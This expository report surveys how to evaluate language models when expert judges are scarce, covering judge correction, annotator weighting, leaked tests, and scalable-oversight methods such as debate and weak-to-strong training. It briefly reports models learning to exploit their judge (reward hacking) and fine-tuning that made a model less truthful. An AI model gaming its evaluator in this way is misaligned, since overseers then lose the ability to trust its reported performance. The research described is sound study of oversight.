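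Having several people judge each item uses up the budget quickly. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan to test translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two varieties of Oshiwambo, which is spoken in Namibia and Angola. Five to ten native speakers of each variety will rate the same 50 items. Ten raters would make 500 judgements, but even if all 50 translations were good, this would only show that the error rate is below about 6%. If the 500 judgements covered 500 different items and all were good, they would show that it is below 0.6%, though nobody would notice a rater's mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for two people to judge part of the sample, to measure how often they disagree, and for one person to judge the rest.

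The raters will come from about 40 volunteers who already support the project. The planners admit that this could bias the results, and adding more raters from the same group would not remove that bias.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

An LLM judge can mark every answer, but its average mark may be far from the truth. An expert's average mark over 100 random answers is unbiased but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the expert's marks to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it.

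Suppose a judge accepts 57% of 10,000 Greenlandic sentences. An expert and the judge both mark another 100 random sentences from the same source, of which the expert accepts 51 and the judge 58. The judge was seven percentage points too generous on those 100, so the corrected estimate for the collection is 57 − 7 = 50%. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-f_i\right)$$

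The first term is the judge's average over the *N* sentences that only it has marked. The second is the correction, where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the expert's mark and *f*<sub>i</sub> is the judge's mark on the same sentence, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. However biased the judge is, the estimate is correct on average. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

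When the expert and the judge each accept half the sentences, a single expert mark has a variance of 0.25. If they agree on 90% of sentences, the difference *y* − *f* is 0 for those and 1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is only 0.1. With 10,000 sentences that only the judge has marked, 100 expert marks then give an estimate as precise as 244 expert marks would alone, and the margin of error falls from about ten percentage points to six. But at 70% agreement, the difference has a variance of 0.3, which is higher than that of the expert mark itself. The corrected estimate is then only as precise as one from 83 expert marks, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the 100 expert marks alone.

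Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge's marks a weight *λ*:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\right),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the expert's marks alone. The best weight, *λ*\*, is higher when the judge's marks follow the expert's more closely. The table shows how many expert marks it would take to get the same precision without a judge, if the expert has marked 100:

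| Agreement with the expert | Without the weight | Best weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 244 | 0.79 | 273 |
| 80% | 123 | 0.59 | 155 |
| 70% | 83 | 0.40 | 119 |
| 50% (chance) | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues write that their method always improves on using the expert labels alone, but they prove this only for a large number of labels, and the people who most need the method have few. The developer has to estimate the best weight from those same few labels, and a poor estimate adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* when this noise outweighs the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between judge and expert is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.10 with 100 labels, 0.19 with 30 and 0.35 with ten.

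In Arabov and Khaybullina's study, LLM judges' marks for the correctness of Bashkir had a correlation of only 0.16 with native speakers' marks. By this rule of thumb, combining the LLM marks with 30 expert marks would give a worse estimate than using the expert marks alone. With 100 expert marks, even giving the LLM marks the best possible weight would help only as much as adding about three more expert marks.

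The method can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Mani and colleagues tested it on protein data with 20 expert labels and a correlation of 0.81, its intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the expert labels alone. Splitting the labels in half, and using each half to set the weight for the other, fixes this, but the judge then has to be better for the method to help.

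Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit that applies even to well-tuned methods. For true-or-false marks on random samples, if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, no unbiased method can make the expert marks worth more than twice their number. The 90% row in the table exceeds this limit because the model there is right only half the time, so the judge is far more accurate than the model. In a small domain the two are often equally unreliable, so the limit applies.

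A judge can agree with the expert on most answers and still add no information. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the expert on 95% of answers. Developers should therefore look at how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the expert's.

The method gives an average for the collection but doesn't identify the wrong sentences, so it can help a developer choose between two models but not clean a training set. The basic version also needs the expert to judge a random sample of items, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that can use earlier answers to choose the next item.

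### Weighing annotators who disagree

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each one is without an answer key:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. For each annotator, make a table of how often they gave each answer when each answer was the correct one.
3. Work out the probable answer to each item again, giving more weight to annotators whose tables show fewer mistakes.
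4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the tables show that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first accepts a sentence and the other two reject it. If the sentence was equally likely to be acceptable or not before anyone judged it, the odds that it is acceptable are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 8.4$$

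That is a probability of 89%, although a majority vote would have rejected the sentence. The tables also show which annotators lean towards accepting or rejecting. An annotator who accepts nearly everything provides little evidence by accepting a sentence but strong evidence by rejecting it.

With five possible answers, each table has 25 entries, too many to estimate well if each expert has judged only 30 items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the method with a simpler one called GLAD, which needs only one number for each annotator's ability and one for each item's difficulty.

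Multiplying the odds works for annotators, as it does for sources, only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose four of five annotators learned their plants from a book that copied the botanist's mistake of 1920, and the fifth learned from a healer. On the misnamed plant, the four outvote the fifth. The method then counts the fifth annotator's correct answer as a mistake and gives that annotator less weight. If it estimates that each of the four is right 95% of the time and the fifth 85%, it will calculate odds of about 23,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong plant.

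Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for LLM judges. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges are worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

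The correlation between judges on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" were answers that many people had given.

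The formula applies to human experts too. If five language teachers studied the same grammar book and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.7 independent experts, and adding more teachers like them would never raise the total above two. A developer who can afford one more expert should look for somebody who learned the language from a different source.

An outsider can also reveal a mistake that a whole group shares. For *MENLO* (2025), a contractor supplied three annotators for each of 47 languages, and the researchers hired and trained another expert for each of 43 of those languages. Comparing the expert's answers with the group's exposed severe errors and blind spots. When they disagree, somebody still has to find out who is right, because the expert may speak a different dialect.

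### Disagreement worth keeping

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one correct answer. If northerners use a sentence that southerners consider wrong, and most annotators are southerners, the method will treat the northern annotators as unreliable and give less weight to their judgements of other sentences too.

Taking a majority vote on each item can erase a dialect. If a fifth of speakers use a form and a developer picks three annotators at random, a majority will accept the form only about 10% of the time. Requiring annotators to agree can have the same effect. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in models' answers. Two people read each answer, and the researchers kept an error only if one reader marked it and the other confirmed it. This removes careless marks, but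 if only 30% of a country's people would recognise a regional mistake, both readers will recognise it 9% of the time.

Gentler pressure may have a similar effect. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, had three native speakers label each language's examples. Where agreement was low, the organisers told the annotators and asked them to review their work, without pointing to particular items. This let annotators correct slips, and it was better than showing them which answers were in the minority. But an annotator with an unusual and correct view might still have given it up.

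Legal experts also disagree. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three of them judged whether each excerpt from a system's technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of legal judgement, but a single score can't show how much of it came from different readings of the law and how much from oversights.

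Selecting experts who agree with the designers makes a test more consistent but may hide disagreement among experts. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal test, had 39 legal experts. To lead the checking, the researchers chose the 17 whose work best matched their own requirements and reasoning. Lawyers from another school of thought would have been less likely to be chosen.

Developers can separate mistakes from real disagreement by asking annotators for reasons and repeating some items a few weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer was probably unsure, while one who gives the same answer for the same reason probably holds a different view. Developers should store that view with the annotator's dialect, school or jurisdiction. Asking "Would people in your village say this?" instead of "Is this correct?" also helps, because two villages can then give different answers that are both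 true.

Keeping every view is sometimes a mistake, though. If two magistrates' courts interpret the same by-law differently, a model should report both readings. But once a higher court has settled the question, it is wrong for the model to present them as equal.

### A health test that chatbot users wrote and marked

The health test by Hamna and colleagues shows what a community can contribute on a small budget. Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions for 10 rupees each. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was whether women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children.

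Three models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, marked the answers. A worker earned 20 rupees (about 23 US cents) for rating an answer on four criteria and recording a spoken reason for each rating. In a separate task, workers chose the better of two answers. They also adapted 260 existing English questions into each of the three languages, but the researchers left these 780 versions out of the test because many made little sense outside the original conversation. If each task was done only once, the workers' pay for the whole project came to about 113,000 rupees ($1,300). That doesn't include the coordinators or researchers, and the five organisations received nothing for their time.

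The workers preferred the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred those of the Indian model Sarvam-M. The two LLM judges gave nearly every answer high marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers'. At 0.13, using the judges' scores in prediction-powered inference would add the equivalent of fewer than two human ratings to every 100. The low correlation could also come from inconsistent human ratings, so it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong.

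The workers were confident about clarity and relevance but found accuracy hard to judge, even though the researchers asked only for a general impression. The researchers had no expert-written answers to compare with, partly because writing them would have taken too much of the experts' time. The test is therefore better evidence of which answers people find useful than of which are medically correct. All but one of the people who wrote the questions had been to university, and all were aged 19 to 36, so even the questions about caring for the elderly came from young adults.

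The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One preferred a reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic answer that sent the patient to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers built a broad set of criteria from these views instead of choosing one. This method suited the organisations, which had time for a few hours of conversation but not for marking hundreds of answers.

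### Tired experts and leaked questions

An expert will probably judge the 300th item less carefully than the first. Developers can reduce the effects of tiredness by keeping sessions short and shuffling the items, so that the expert doesn't judge all the items in one dialect while tired. Repeating a few early items near the end shows whether the expert's standards have changed. Workers in Hamna and colleagues' study found it quicker and easier to compare two answers than to rate one, but a comparison can't show that both answers are wrong.

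The same people may also be working for several projects. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes concerns that a small pool of multilingual academics does much of the annotation for low-resource languages. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to judge models' business decisions, warns that adding new models becomes harder over time because the organisation loses access to the original experts.

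Questions with fixed answers make better use of a scarce expert's time. Once an expert has supplied the correct endings for 300 Greenlandic verbs, a program can use them to mark any number of future models. If the models write free answers, an expert has to spend another 50 hours marking each new model. Fixed answers can't test everything, so it makes sense to use them where they work and save the expert's time for judging meaning and natural usage.

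If the questions in a fixed-answer test also appear in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, recommends questions written by native speakers, reviewed by the community and checked for this overlap.

One solution is to publish a random third of the questions as examples and keep the rest private. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 60% on the private ones, it has probably memorised the published ones. A body that speakers trust, such as Greenland's Language Secretariat, could hold the private questions and run the tests. Keeping questions private would also suit healers who agree to their knowledge being used in a test but not to its publication. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, so the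 body holding it should let a few independent experts inspect it.

Even a private test leaks when someone sends its questions to a company's model, unless the company agrees not to store or train on them. A test also becomes less useful if developers adjust a model again and again until its score rises, so they need one set of expert-marked questions for development and another that they use rarely. Legal tests also go out of date, so each by-law question needs a date and a place. When a council changes the months in which dogs must be on a lead, its clerk can write a new question and keep the old one for cases from before the change.

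## Supervising answers that the available people cannot judge directly

A clerk who has a by-law can write a reliable question about it. But sometimes nobody available can mark a model's answers reliably, because the last healer who knew a remedy has died or the only person free to check the model's Greenlandic is a second-year student. Better sampling won't help in these cases. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising a model on questions that its supervisor can't answer. They mostly have in mind future models that know more than any person, whereas in a small domain the supervisor may know little and the model may know no more.

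That weakens the main proposals, because most of them are ways of getting out of a model something it already knows.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models' arguments | A less informed judge's verdict | The side that is right can show the judge something decisive |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor's labels, some of them wrong | A model that outperforms its supervisor | The model knows the subject and doesn't copy the supervisor's mistakes |
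| Easy-to-hard training | Correct labels on easy cases | Answers to hard cases | Hard cases follow the same rules as easy ones |
| Consistency | Questions without labels | Labels that fit together | The labels that fit together best are the true ones |
| Peer prediction | Reports from several people or models | A score for each report | The reports agree because of the truth, not because of a shared mistake |

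### Debate before a judge who knows less

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other while a person decides which has given the most true and useful information. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth, since the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. In theory, perfect debaters would let a judge with limited time settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, whereas a judge without debaters could settle only those in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check.

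In their first experiment, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% when two debaters who argued for different digits chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't alter the pixels, so all the evidence was genuine.

In a debate about a text, quotations can help a judge who can't read the text itself. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and quoted passages from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

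In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a text hidden from the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three short turns. People recruited online chose a statement before and after reading one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while other participants, who had a single adviser, ended at about 50%. But the judges who read debates had started below chance, and there were only about 90 of them, so their final accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. Debate corrected some wrong beliefs but did not make the judges reliable. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

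Debate helped models less as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The researchers also prompted copies of Claude with right or wrong beliefs and had them deliberate in threes. Copies in a correct minority gave up their answer 26% of the time, compared with only 18% for copies in a wrong minority. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, the wrong minority gave up its answer more often.

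*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the mixed results. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second accepted or criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a program could check every answer in this study, which is rarely possible for a folk remedy.

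Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by 2.8% and 3.7%.

Developers can also use the verdicts as rewards in training. Carro and colleagues describe their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), as the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing the task properly. They also cite work in which debaters improved at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge.

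Of the three domains, by-laws are the best suited to debate. In the case of the dog in the park, one debater could quote the version in force on 20 September and the other the version from November, and a resident could tell which applied by comparing dates. If neither debater had found the September text, both would quote genuine law that didn't apply. Someone who knows the court rulings would still have to decide whether a trailing lead counts as a lead.

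A debater can quote an official grammar to show that a Greenlandic ending is wrong. Both sides in a debate over the meaning of *isersimavunga* could find real web pages that support them, some machine-translated. If the debate is about an unwritten remedy, neither side has anything to quote, so the judge can only go by which argument sounds better. Developers could test in advance whether their critic has more relevant knowledge than their judge, but they would need experts to mark answers.

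### Labels that are wrong, and labels that are easy

The founding experiment on weak-to-strong training, by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, appeared in December 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap GPT-4 had closed between the small model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels:

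$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak supervisor scored 60%, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the strong model would have recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. In predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the closest of these tasks to alignment work, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

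GPT-4 could correct its supervisor's errors because it had already learned the tasks from a vast amount of English text. The weak labels mainly showed it which of its abilities to use. A model trained on little Greenlandic has learned much less to begin with, and rewarding its confidence would strengthen its errors as well as its knowledge.

The type of mistake matters as much as the number. Suppose the second-year student marks 1,000 Greenlandic sentences and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random, a capable model can still learn the correct pattern from the other 800. But if all 200 come from misreading *-sima-* the same way, the model can easily learn the misreading too. An outsider who labels remedies by relying on one old book would also make consistent errors. A law student's labels on by-laws are more promising, because the model was trained on a lot of English law, but even a strong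 model can't infer which months one town specifies.

Easy-to-hard training avoids wrong labels by using only cases that the supervisor can judge. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones. Training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones gave. They also point out that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so buying easy labels can be the better choice.

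This should work for regular Greenlandic verbs, because long forms follow the same rules as short ones, but it should fail where the hard cases are exceptions. The Yiddish model that Katz and colleagues retrained did far worse on the irregular verb "to be" than on regular forms. By-laws have both kinds of hard case. A model that has learned to read dates in simple by-laws can probably read them in long ones, but those simple by-laws won't teach it how a court interprets "on a lead".

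Exceptions to general rules about remedies and wild food can be fatal. A beginner could label only the common edible mushrooms, and a model trained on those labels might make the same mistake as the Facebook chatbot.

### Asking a model to agree with itself

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues did without a supervisor's labels altogether. Their version for large datasets works like this:

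1. The model labels every question, for instance marking each proposed solution to a mathematics problem right or wrong.
2. A program changes labels that contradict each other, such as two different final answers to one problem both marked right.
3. The researchers divide the questions into parts. For each part, they train a copy of the model on all the others and have it label that part again.
4. They train the model on the new labels and repeat steps 3 and 4.

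The aim is a set of labels *D* with a high value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label *y*<sub>i</sub> from its question *x*<sub>i</sub> and all the other labelled questions. *I*(*D*) counts the contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two. No term in the formula measures whether the labels are true, but the method matched training on correct labels at checking school mathematics and recognising common misconceptions, and it beat training on crowd workers' labels at judging which replies were helpful.

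According to the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods succeed when the model's expectations before the task approximate the process that produced the data well. This condition plausibly holds for school mathematics in English. But a model's expectations about Greenlandic may come largely from English and Danish, and then the most coherent labels would suit those languages instead.

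The method can score a consistent error higher than the truth. Suppose *-sima-* marks a lasting result in six of ten sentences and the past tense in the other four. A model that can't distinguish the two uses can only predict each label from how common it is among the other nine, plus one imaginary example of each label to keep probabilities from reaching 0% or 100%. If all ten sentences are labelled "past tense", the model gives each label a probability of 91%. With the true labels, it gives 55% to each of the six and 36% to each of the four. The method therefore scores the first labelling higher, although six of its ten labels are wrong. The check for contradictions doesn't help, because labelling all ten sentences "past tense" creates no contradiction.

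Wen and colleagues found another limit of the method when they tested it on a preference they had made up, for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems pointed to that preference. A community's standard for a good answer could be just as hard to discover without asking anyone.

Elicitation is most useful when a model has learned something but leaves it out of its answers, as with the less famous thinkers in Peterson's test of chatbots. If a town's by-law or a local remedy was never in the model's training data, its labels may agree with each other but match the ministry's template or the next valley's recipe instead.

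### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

Peer prediction scores people by comparing their reports with other people's. Simply paying for agreement would encourage everyone to give the answer they expect to be popular. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published a way round this, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Someone who gives answer *k* earns

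$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

plus a second score for accurate predictions. Here *x̄*<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who gave that answer, and *ȳ*<sub>k</sub> is the (geometric) average of the shares they predicted. An answer earns money if it is more common than people expected.

Suppose 60% of the people in a district say that healers boil a plant's leaves and 40% say they boil the root, but on average people predicted that 75% would say leaves and 25% root. The answer "root" scores log(40/25), or about 0.47, and "leaves" scores log(60/75), or about −0.22. Prelec proved that each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same expectations and differ only in what they have learned since.

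The score can also pick out a correct minority. People who know it is the root have often heard others mistakenly say the leaves, so they expect that answer, while people who believe it is the leaves expect almost no one to say the root. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested this idea in 2017 with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted produced 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

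*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. The method scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model, called the expert, predict what a third model will answer. The expert can be very weak. In one experiment, malicious fine-tuning had made an eight-billion-parameter model less truthful, and retraining it with rewards from a model about 60 times smaller restored most of the lost truthfulness.

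That experiment repaired a model that had already learned the correct answers. If several models share a mistake about *-sima-*, one model's wrong answer predicts the next model's answer very well, so it earns a high score. The same happens with people who all learned from the botanist's book.

Of the three domains, peer prediction best fits language, for questions about usage, because the community's reports are close to being the truth. A researcher could ask Greenlanders which ending they write and which they think others write, and the scoring would discourage them from claiming the official *-vavut* if they write *-vagut*. The method needs a fair number of speakers, though, because in a group of five, one person's answer changes the share choosing an ending by 20 percentage points. For a remedy, it can reward honest reports of what healers do, but it can't show whether the tea lowers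 a fever. Polling residents about a by-law makes little sense when the council has the text.

### Alignment research has too few judges too

Few people can judge whether a proposed AI safety study is worth doing, and no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can judge proposals in their place. A Claude model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. If every session ran to its planned length, this took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the finished test.

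The researchers disagreed a great deal. Before discussion, one person's preference matched that of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among judgements that people reported with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues credit this increase to the combination of discussion and the confidence filter, but the filter seems to have contributed more. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. Among confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so that rise could be due to chance.

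They then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated human agreement to 77%. This figure therefore applies to clear cases, not to research proposals in general.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs, and most other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If both figures come from the same setup, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which points to a bias and not just ignorance. The instructions told models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but their explanations suggest they often did. Hiding the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

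Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. Because the test has 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Models do much better at alignment research when the result doesn't depend on opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best methods significantly reduced them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems with measurable results, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time. But a model that excels at research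 with measurable results may still be a poor judge of which research to do. Similarly, a developer shouldn't assume that a model that writes fluent Greenlandic or finds the right by-law can judge a disputed sentence or an unsettled point of law.

The recordings of the discussions also show why experts disagree. About 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what matters. Discussion can clear up a misreading in minutes, and could do the same for two Greenlandic speakers who had read a sentence differently. Differences in expectations and values may remain however long people talk.

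### When the best answer is "I don't know"

If no method can establish the right answer, a model can still be useful by declining to give one. Most tests discourage this. In 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a test which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, and scoring it as follows:

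| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*t*/(1 − *t*) |

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering earns it *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%.

Developers can use this score as a reward in training. In another method, R-Tuning, they first ask a model questions with known answers, then fine-tune it to express uncertainty about the ones it got wrong. Both methods need an answer key. Three hundred verb endings from a Greenlandic expert would be enough for verbs, but training on them might teach the model nothing about when to doubt its knowledge of plants. The model's own confidence can't replace the answer key, because a model can be very sure of a wrong answer, as Keisha and colleagues found.

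OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how abstaining can reduce mistakes. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

Keeping only the verdicts that judges are confident in can raise accuracy but leave most questions unanswered. Carro and colleagues tested this on verdicts that human judges gave after a debate. When they kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts were left. Out of 100 questions, a user would then get about 21 right answers and seven wrong ones, instead of 61 and 39.

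A test of abstention needs both questions that the model should decline and questions that it should answer. The first kind is easy to write, because anyone can invent a plant or ask about a by-law that a town never made. But a model might pass this part by declining whenever a name is unfamiliar, and it would then decline questions about real plants in Papua New Guinea, whose names are unfamiliar too. The second kind should therefore include obscure questions that somebody can answer. The results should give the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, separately for each language and subject.

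An average answer rate across languages could hide that a model answers nearly everything in Danish and declines most questions in Greenlandic. Those refusals may be honest, but Greenlanders would soon learn to ask in Danish. A refusal does less harm if it includes somewhere else to ask, such as the council clerk for a question about a by-law, though there may be nobody left to ask about a folk remedy.

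The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer hurts the user *c* times as much as a right one helps, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). For the months in a dog by-law, *c* might be 3, and the threshold 75%. For whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, *c* might be 1,000, and the threshold 99.9%. To show that a model's answers are that reliable, an expert would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Until an expert has done this, the model should decline to identify mushrooms for eating, even though most of its answers might be right.
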